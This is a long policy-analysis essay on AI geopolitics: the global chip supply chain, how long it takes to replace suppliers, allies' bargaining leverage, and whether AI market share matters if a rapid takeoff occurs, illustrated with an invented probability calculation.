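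China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of precise motors, including those in chipmaking machines, robots and drones. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which some power electronics and radar chips require.

In the table below, the fabrication figure comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), the memory figures from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the data centre figure from Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

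| Step | Main suppliers | Where they produce | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Wafers and photoresist | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Mainly Japan | About half of wafers and most photoresist |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Mainly Taiwan | 72.5% of contract chipmaking |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | 50%, 33% and 18% |
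| Rare-earth refining | Chinese companies | China | About 90% |
| Data centres | American cloud companies | Mainly the United States | About 75% of the performance of AI chip clusters (May 2025) |

TSMC's market share understates its importance for AI, because that figure covers all chips, including simple ones that many companies can make. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

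The United States depends on other countries much less for data centres than for chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that this could change, because American AI companies are short of sites and of gas turbines to power them, and voters may eventually stop tolerating new construction. Two of the three main makers of large gas turbines are foreign, one German and one Japanese. Even so, American companies could do without foreign sites, which mainly help them expand faster, but not without Dutch lithography.

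### What the United States makes at home

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Taiwan made 95% of the chips the United States depended on, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. That figure can only be true of advanced chips. Lutnick wanted to raise the American share of world chip output from 2% to 40%, which would take up to $500 billion in investment.

TSMC has promised about half of that. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's planned American investment at $265 billion, for 12 factories and packaging plants, and credits the latest $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan.

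Only one of these factories is making chips. It has produced 4-nanometre-class chips in Arizona since late 2024, with yields similar to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC expects the second factory to make 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027, and the third to make more advanced ones by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 but did not announce when production would start.

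The chips also need packaging. In June 2025, TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC had sent the first chips made in Arizona for Apple, Nvidia and AMD to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC began early work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) had dated the plant's first output to 2028. TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S.* (2026).

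TSMC intends to make 30% of its 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. Even if that plan succeeds, most of the best chips will still come from Taiwan. An Arizona factory would keep running if China blockaded Taiwan, which is a large gain. But it would still need machines and engineers from ASML in the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and memory from Korea.

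### What China lacks

China's position is nearly the reverse. It has the minerals and, as Anthropic acknowledges, abundant cheap energy, but it cannot make enough advanced chips. ASML has never been allowed to sell it an EUV machine. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, just behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). But most of SMIC's products are much simpler than an AI processor.

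Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans, which forecasts that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia's output doubled between the two years, the percentage would halve even if Huawei's output stayed the same. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

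Memory may be the first of these gaps to narrow. No Chinese company appears in Counterpoint Research's figures for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but China's CXMT raised its share of all DRAM from 4% to 10% in a year. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking these ordinary memory chips, which is difficult, so CXMT's gain is only a first step.

Anthropic also cites a study which estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Three different ratios are therefore in circulation:

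| What the comparison covers | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |
| Compute available to each country if American controls become stricter | About 11 to 1 |
| Performance of AI chip clusters in each country, May 2025 | 5 to 1 |

The ratios differ mainly because Chinese companies use many foreign-made chips that they bought, smuggled or rented. The 11-to-1 figure is based on the assumption that the United States will close more of these routes. The American advantage would be smaller if smugglers find new ones, and larger if China's installed chips soon become obsolete. The 5-to-1 figure is also more than a year old, and American companies have built a great deal since.

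Any of these ratios would give the United States a large advantage in running AI researchers. But TSMC made the chips counted for the United States in each ratio, using Dutch machines.

### How long it would take to replace a supplier

Sytsma puts the time needed to build a chip factory at 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre at 1.25 to 5.5 years, and therefore assumes in modelling that a country takes between about two and seven years to close half of a hardware gap. Leicht, in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls 18 to 24 months a realistic benchmark for a big data centre. These figures are based on how fast people build today.

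TSMC's second Arizona factory is a useful example because an experienced, well-funded company is building it with machines that already exist. In December 2022, the company announced that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026 (TSMC, 2022).

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Construction under way | December 2022 |
| Building complete | 2025 |
| First machines due to arrive | Last quarter of 2026 |
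| Volume production (target) | Second half of 2027 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the date for the machines. If TSMC meets its current target, the whole project will have taken nearly five years, close to the middle of the RAND range. About two of those years will have passed between finishing the building and starting volume production.

A superintelligence could greatly speed up some of this work by designing the factory, planning the deliveries and finding the causes of defects. Anthropic expects advanced AI to compress research and development in semiconductors, and Davidson and Aschenbrenner both expect robots to do the building eventually. Part of the delay is also a choice. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC has gone from building four factory phases a year to nine in recent years. However, that figure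 counts how many phases it builds at once, and building more of them does not make each one faster.

The physical steps are harder to speed up. TrendForce reports that investors regard the cleanrooms, pipes and wiring as the key to shortening the schedule in Arizona, and that TSMC planned to send more people from Taiwan to work on them. Once the machines are in place, qualifying the production lines can take up to a year, and longer for the most advanced chips (TrendForce, 2025). Making such a chip involves more than 1,000 steps, so a wafer spends roughly three months in the factory. Engineers can test some steps separately, but they have to wait for finished wafers to learn whether the whole process works.

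Suppose a factory takes four years: two to build, one to equip and one to qualify. If AI and robots halve every stage, it takes two years, which is still four times as long as A's six-month lead. A would have to do everything eight times as fast to finish within its lead, and a single wafer's journey through the factory would take half of those six months. A would probably need a new way of making chips, which a superintelligence might find but would then have to test and build.

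Replacing ASML would take longer than copying a factory that uses ASML's machines. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to take EUV from research to mass production. China has spent heavily on a rival machine, and its engineers had reportedly finished a prototype by early 2025, but the prototype had not made a working chip by the end of that year. A superintelligence could shorten the research, but it would still need suppliers able to polish mirrors to within the width of a few atoms, and those suppliers are currently German.

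A leader that wanted many more chips next year could not simply pay for them, because ASML cannot expand quickly even to serve willing customers. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, which together would be a 69% rise in two years. ASML expects this to fall short of demand in both years (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Chipmakers are already trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

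### Whether the leader needs new chips at all

Someone who believes in a fast takeoff can accept all of this and reply that A won't need new chips soon enough for its dependence on suppliers to matter. If the suppliers stop deliveries, A's existing chips will keep working, and better software will let them do more.

Suppose A and B both double their stock of chips every year until the suppliers side with B and cut A off. Six months later, B has about 41% more chips than before and A has the same number. If A's systems have become 64 times as capable in that time, the embargo has made little difference. If A's software progress has become very slow, B will have eight times its original stock after three years, while A will still have only its original, aging chips.

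A can therefore become independent of foreign suppliers much more easily if automated research takes off on a fixed stock of chips. If experiments need more and more compute, as in the less favourable of Whitfill and Wu's two calculations, A depends on its suppliers during the takeoff itself. Most of the delays in building factories would then occur when A most needs more chips.

Conversion also needs supplies, because although A could attack a rival's networks with the chips it has, drones and robots need motors, batteries and magnets. If B is China, A would have to get most of its refined rare earths from the country it was trying to overpower. Stockpiles would help for a while. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and to guarantee it a minimum price so that it could build a second magnet factory. That factory was due to open in 2028,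 so even with government money, a replacement source would take about three years.

### Governments that have cut off supplies

China gave the clearest demonstration of a supplier's power in 2025. In April, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some carmakers outside China had to stop production. In October, China announced much wider rules, under which foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Companies making advanced chips would have had to apply case by case.

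The American and Chinese presidents met at the end of that month, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a new rule, also for a year, that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had used its control of minerals to weaken an American restriction on technology exports. The effect was limited, since the United States kept its ban on selling China its most advanced chips, but the episode shows that a country behind in AI can hurt a leader that acts against it.

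A dispute over much simpler chips had a similar result. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts that cost a few cents each, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. The leading AI power would need to secure supplies of cheap components like these as well as the better-known ones.

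America's allies have mostly used their positions in the chip supply chain against China. The Netherlands has refused to license exports of EUV machines there, and in April 2025 it extended its licensing rules to more of the equipment used to inspect and measure chips. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a licence to supply. Taiwan has also tried to use chips for its own ends. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office, but suspended them within days.

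In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promised to cooperate on supplies for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which control the two steps in the supply chain that are hardest to replace, took part in the first meeting without signing. Such a declaration can help governments plan together, but it doesn't add production capacity, such as new refineries.

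None of these allies has cut off the United States, and they have good reasons not to. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, ASML relies on American parts, and TSMC earns most of its money from American customers. A war over Taiwan or pressure from China is more likely to cause a shortage than an ally's refusal. But this record comes from years when the United States offered its allies protection and trade, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a country that seemed close to dominating both them and China.

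### The case for bargaining now

Leicht thinks most countries will never build frontier AI and should use what they have to secure access to it. A country with a vital export, such as ASML's machines or Korean memory, can ask for access in exchange for continued supply. Others can offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres. Mallaby similarly advises European leaders to give up on complete independence and strengthen companies such as ASML, so that they have something to bargain with.

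Access became a practical problem in April 2026, when the first group of organisations that could use Mythos Preview included no foreign firms or governments. Leicht writes that the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to widen the group. By late May, a few American companies had had the most capable model to themselves for almost two months. Leicht fears that such delays will add up once models can speed up research and production across an economy.

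He would prefer countries to make deals with AI companies instead of with the American government. If a country can get a one-gigawatt data centre built within one to two years, it can ask the company that uses it for the same models American customers get. The company then has a reason to lobby Washington on that country's behalf. The Americans would also lose something by breaking the deal, because the data centre would be on foreign soil.

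Countries that have tried to bargain for access have had poor results so far. Leicht says that the United Arab Emirates had to work so hard for permission to import chips that it couldn't ask for much else. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States that was supposed to include data centres. American negotiators then brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI backed out of its part of the plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht replies that countries negotiated these deals before they knew how much access would matter. But the results also suggest that land and electricity give a country fairly little leverage, because many others can offer them.

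Vital exports should be worth more, but South Korea's position in memory chips did not protect its access to Fable 5. In the same interview, the host, Tom Reed, cites a Wired report on the American order that halted use of Fable 5. According to the report, one reason was that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China. SK Telecom belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix, which makes half of the world's HBM. Leicht points out that the order did not single out allies, since it applied to American users too.

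One reason may be that companies and governments want different things. ASML made a profit of €4.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by selling as many machines as it could, and the Dutch government would have to overrule it to use those machines as a threat. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites industry sources who think TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more openly. Analysts had already expected the company to raise prices by 3–5% in 2026, and by more than 10% at its American plants, but higher prices bring Taiwan money and don't give it access to anything.

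### The case that the leverage expires

A supplier's threat works only while the leader needs the supplier. Leicht concedes that equipment can become obsolete and that "bottlenecks can be blown open". If A's superintelligence finds a way to make chips without EUV, the Netherlands loses its influence once the new process works. Its influence may shrink even earlier, because A can accept a short interruption if it knows a replacement is coming.

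Taiwan shows how a supplier can lose leverage without any new technology. Under American pressure, it agreed in January 2026 that its companies would invest $250 billion directly in the United States, and agreed to another $250 billion to help bring the rest of the supply chain there. Each factory in Arizona makes the United States a little less dependent on Taiwan. TSMC plans to keep about 70% of its most advanced production outside the United States, which slows the decline in American dependence but does not stop it.

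In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judge that Europe's main strategic levers, including ASML, give it only limited influence. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Segal says that if AI can rapidly improve itself, middle powers may never catch up.

Both cases can be right about different periods. The build times suggest that the allies' leverage would last for years after human-level AI if progress is gradual, and perhaps longer in lithography. If takeoff lasts weeks, they may never get to use it, because they can only threaten to withhold future chips and A can win with the ones it has. Either way, a supplier should bargain before A automates its research. It should also ask for things that A can't easily take back, such as data centres on its own territory or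 a share in the AI companies, rather than a promise of future access that A may later have no reason to keep.

The suppliers could also threaten to build their own frontier AI. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers could do this for about $500 billion over four years, less than twice what TSMC plans to spend in America, by pooling their money, talent and control over supplies. He doubts that any finance ministry would agree, since the project would have no obvious customers and the United States could pressure its members to stop. Four years is also a long time to chase a leader that is speeding up. The threat might still improve the terms Washington offers if the countries can convince it that they would fund the project.

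### Whether allies' use of American AI protects American supplies

If Anthropic is right that a strong lead attracts partners who then strengthen that lead, customers in allied countries are worth more to A than the money they pay.

The mechanism is plausible. If ASML's engineers design their machines with A's models, a break would hurt both sides. The damage would be greater if Dutch banks and ministries also ran on A's systems. But dependence can also cause resentment. A country that loses access to a model without warning has a reason to look for a second supplier, and the halt to Fable 5 cut off every foreign customer this way.

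There is little evidence that use of American AI has affected any government's decisions about exports. The Dutch had kept EUV machines from China for years before language models became important, largely because of American pressure, shared security worries and the American parts in ASML's products. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 even though Chinese companies badly wanted American chips. Military protection and control over components therefore seem to influence these decisions more than who supplies a country's AI.

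That could change as AI takes over more of the economy. If B's customers include the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, B could threaten to switch off systems that their companies and governments rely on unless these countries stop supplying A. This is the most direct way B's market share could hurt a leader that doesn't need customers' money or data.

A would not need a large share of the world market to prevent it. Those four economies account for only about 7% of world output, so A's 10% share of world AI use could cover all of them. Which countries use A's AI matters far more for securing supplies than how many do. China's rare earths would remain a problem, because A could not expect to win over a rival by selling it AI.

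## Strategy papers that give market share a value of its own

American officials want a far larger share of world AI use than country A would need to keep its suppliers on its side. Sriram Krishnan, who said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", wants most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. He suggested counting the tokens that each country's technology processes, although Axios points out that this would be hard for Chinese systems.

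The case for market share does not require AI to be an ordinary technology. If takeoff comes late or never happens, the country accumulates money and political influence from foreign customers for decades. If takeoff comes soon, the country has lost little by winning those customers, as long as it did not give up its lead to do so.

### Krishnan's metric and American export policy

In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), Krishnan compares AI to the internet in the 1990s and says the United States could gain "an insurmountable lead". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, gives the reasoning: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, market share produces the lead. Krishnan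 doesn't say which premise of the opposing argument he rejects, but his comparison with the internet makes sense only if no takeoff is near. His superior, David Sacks, openly rejected a rapid takeoff because the leading models were clustering.

The government pursues market share through an export programme that President Trump created by executive order. Groups of companies propose packages covering everything from hardware to applications, and American diplomats offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Their packages get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Since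 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal.

The department now calls this the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "super intelligence", but the packages contain less advanced AI than that. Salesforce's package, for example, runs AI agents on the company's cloud software.

Being chosen gets a company government help but no contract, so the 33 packages do not show that American exports have grown. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. In that case the programme would add nothing to America's market share.

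The U.S. government pursues market share for chips in some places and restricts sales in others. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal to export tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips. About a week earlier, the department had announced its rule against Chinese companies using American chips remotely. The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report naming the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. If the government cared only about market share, it would have made these sales easier.

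The department has also approved shipments of AI chips to China. Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the approvals raised doubts about the department's national security reviews. In 2025 Krishnan defended such sales, saying that China got only older chips, in limited numbers, and that each sale took revenue from Huawei. Dario Amodei objected that even older American chips help Chinese companies improve their models, which then compete with American ones. If Amodei is right, selling chips to China could lower America's market share in models, so the policy could fail by Krishnan's own metric.

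### Use at home and infrastructure abroad

Jeffrey Ding wrote RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, he says the "diffusion marathon" he prefers to a sprint would take decades and have no obvious finish line. Electrification did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo. Ding would judge a country by whether small firms in Iowa, or in the Chinese province of Qinghai, use what the leading laboratories invent.

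Ding also denies that AI capability turns quickly into military power. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he writes that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and an army would have far more to reorganise.

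In the same essay, from May 2026, Ding mocks forecasts that always put AGI two years away. That criticism looks weaker since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. His point about reorganisation holds up better, because improved AI does not by itself change how an army works.

Ding's argument is about domestic use, so it supports Krishnan only indirectly, through timing. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls have more time to backfire by pushing China to develop its own advanced chips. Ding also doubts that anyone can divide the world into American and Chinese technology. The American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, so one customer can count towards both countries' shares.

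In CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, from August 2026, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue more directly for winning foreign markets. They think power comes from financing, governing and securing the infrastructure that other countries rely on, such as the Suez Canal in the nineteenth century and communications satellites in the Cold War. Huawei sells governments data centres, cloud services, cooling and training in one package. A supplier with a weaker chip can still win if its package is affordable and it already knows the country's network and ministries.

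Jensen and Atalan want the White House to run a single strategy in response. American development finance would pay for power stations, cable landings and data centres in poorer countries, and the export credit agency would lend to American suppliers.

They neither accept nor deny the four premises. They do not discuss AI that improves itself, and they expect tokens to change the balance of power "over the next generation". If takeoff came within two or three years, many of these projects would open too late to affect it. Their Suez example also supports the other side. Britain opposed the canal, then bought Egypt's 44% shareholding in 1875, once the canal had become essential to British trade. A strong country can therefore sometimes buy a stake in infrastructure that others built, though Britain could do so only because Egypt needed money and was willing to sell.

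### Where being first matters

The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that either leading at the frontier or holding market share will bring lasting dominance. In Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), an interview from September, he compares frontier AI to a car whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers care about the difference, but most people would be content with 100. The best model may matter to a shrinking group of users.

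Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work", which concedes part of the conversion premise. But he sees no finish line and expects the United States and China to keep copying each other, so he rejects durability and, in effect, takeoff. He also thinks users can switch models fairly easily, which makes a large market share less valuable too. The car analogy is weaker if the best AI model can design the next one.

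*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, which makes the case for market share harder to defend. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. Its recommendations include that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure abroad and offer countries an alternative. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would make little sense if the United States could not catch up.

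The CNAS report holds that foreign infrastructure still matters after AGI, but it defines AGI as roughly human-level performance across many tasks. A country could reach that level without being anywhere near 64 times as capable as its rival, so the report does not show that market share would still matter after a full intelligence explosion.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who attacked the loosening of American chip controls in 2025, replied that treating market share as the goal assumes superintelligence won't be built. Companies in an ordinary industry compete for sales, but in a race to superintelligence the prize is the system itself, and Mowshowitz expects compute to decide who builds it. By this reasoning, a country that sells its best chips to protect its lead in chipmaking gives away the compute that is the main benefit of that lead.

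On this view, Krishnan's argument about Huawei fails because Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeds supply. Huawei can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia sells in China. Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere at a profit, so each chip it sells to China is one that an American or allied company does not get. Mowshowitz would even have the American government buy any chips left unsold because of export controls. Huawei's small output and ASML's inability to meet demand support the claim that chips are scarce.

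Krishnan could answer in 2025 that the United States was keeping its best chips at home. One American company planned to run a million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while China got older ones. The Qatar deal covers advanced chips, which makes that answer harder to give. However, Mowshowitz's reply is a weak argument against exporting software, which he wants allies to use widely.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

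Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman offer a way to locate such disagreements in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Foreign Affairs published in January. They ask three questions:

1. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some tasks, poor at others and limited overall?
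2. Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or waiting to imitate others and sell cheaply?

Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

| World | AI | Copying | China | What they advise on markets and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten chip controls as far as possible, together with allies |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Give allies secure access, but selectively |
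| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and strengthen defences |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Spread American systems before China fills the gap |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Get good systems into wide use abroad early |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Spread safe systems without hurrying |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI central to foreign policy |
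| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default |

The claim that market share is irrelevant fits only Worlds One and Two, because the takeoff premise requires superintelligence and the durability premise requires copying to be hard. Whether China is racing affects how urgently the United States has to act, but not whether the claim fits.

Among the other worlds, World Three comes closest to the argument. Sullivan and Feldman write that arriving first could matter even when copying is easy, because the first country starts improving its superintelligence sooner. That country would have to use its advantage before the copies arrived. World Four offers a similar brief opportunity, but China would meanwhile be selling cheap AI around the world.

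Even Worlds One and Two do not make the claim true, because they settle neither conversion nor independence. In World One, the United States needs its allies' help to enforce chip controls. In World Two, it shares AI with allies partly to make its power acceptable to them, so some foreign use still has political value.

The claim fits two of the eight worlds, but the worlds need not be equally likely, so its chance of being true is not necessarily 25%. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely, then check which policies would do harm in the other worlds and which they could reverse. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan similarly called transformative AI within a few years a distinct possibility but not inevitable.

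*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) recommended preparing for gradual change while staying ready for a sprint to AGI, because AGI then seemed unlikely in the near term. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, so planning for the most likely scenario could lead to a different strategy.

### Selling software and selling chips

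If each premise has a 70% chance, the chance that all four hold is 24% only when they are independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on how fast AI improves. There is a 60% chance of very fast progress, which would give each premise a 90% chance, and a 40% chance of slower progress, which would give each a 40% chance. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

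But the chance that all four hold is now much higher:

0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.40

If the premises were always either all true or all false, the chance would be 70%. But some premises, if true, make others less likely, since very fast progress would also give B a stronger motive for sabotage.

In this invented example, the government can gain the same market share by selling scarce chips, which reduces its lead, or by selling software for chips that buyers already own, which doesn't. The extra share is worth 8 points if any of the four premises fails and nothing if all four hold. If all four hold, selling chips also loses the government 20 points, because the lead then decides everything.

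| Chance that all four premises hold | Average result of selling software | Average result of selling chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | +6.1 | +1.3 |
| 40% | +4.8 | −3.2 |
| 70% | +2.4 | −11.6 |

Selling software makes sense unless the government is certain that market share is worthless, but selling chips makes sense only if the chance of that is below 8 ÷ (8 + 20), or about 29%. Linking the premises therefore reverses the decision on chips, even though the government is no more confident in any single premise.

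This calculation is still too favourable to chip sales, because A may need its chips even if market share has some value. Suppose that selling them loses 20 points whenever takeoff and durability both hold, as they do in Worlds One and Two. If the two premises are independent, there is a 49% chance that both hold, and selling chips loses 3.7 points on average. A government can therefore reject the claim that market share is worthless and still refuse to sell chips, as Mowshowitz would.

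The loss also depends on who uses the chips. If American companies rent most of them back, the loss might be 5 points instead of 20, and the sale would gain 3.6 points on average. For the Qatar deal, the American government therefore needs to know who will control the data centres in a crisis. If a takeoff began, it could cut off access to software, though it would lose its customers' trust. It could not easily get the chips back.
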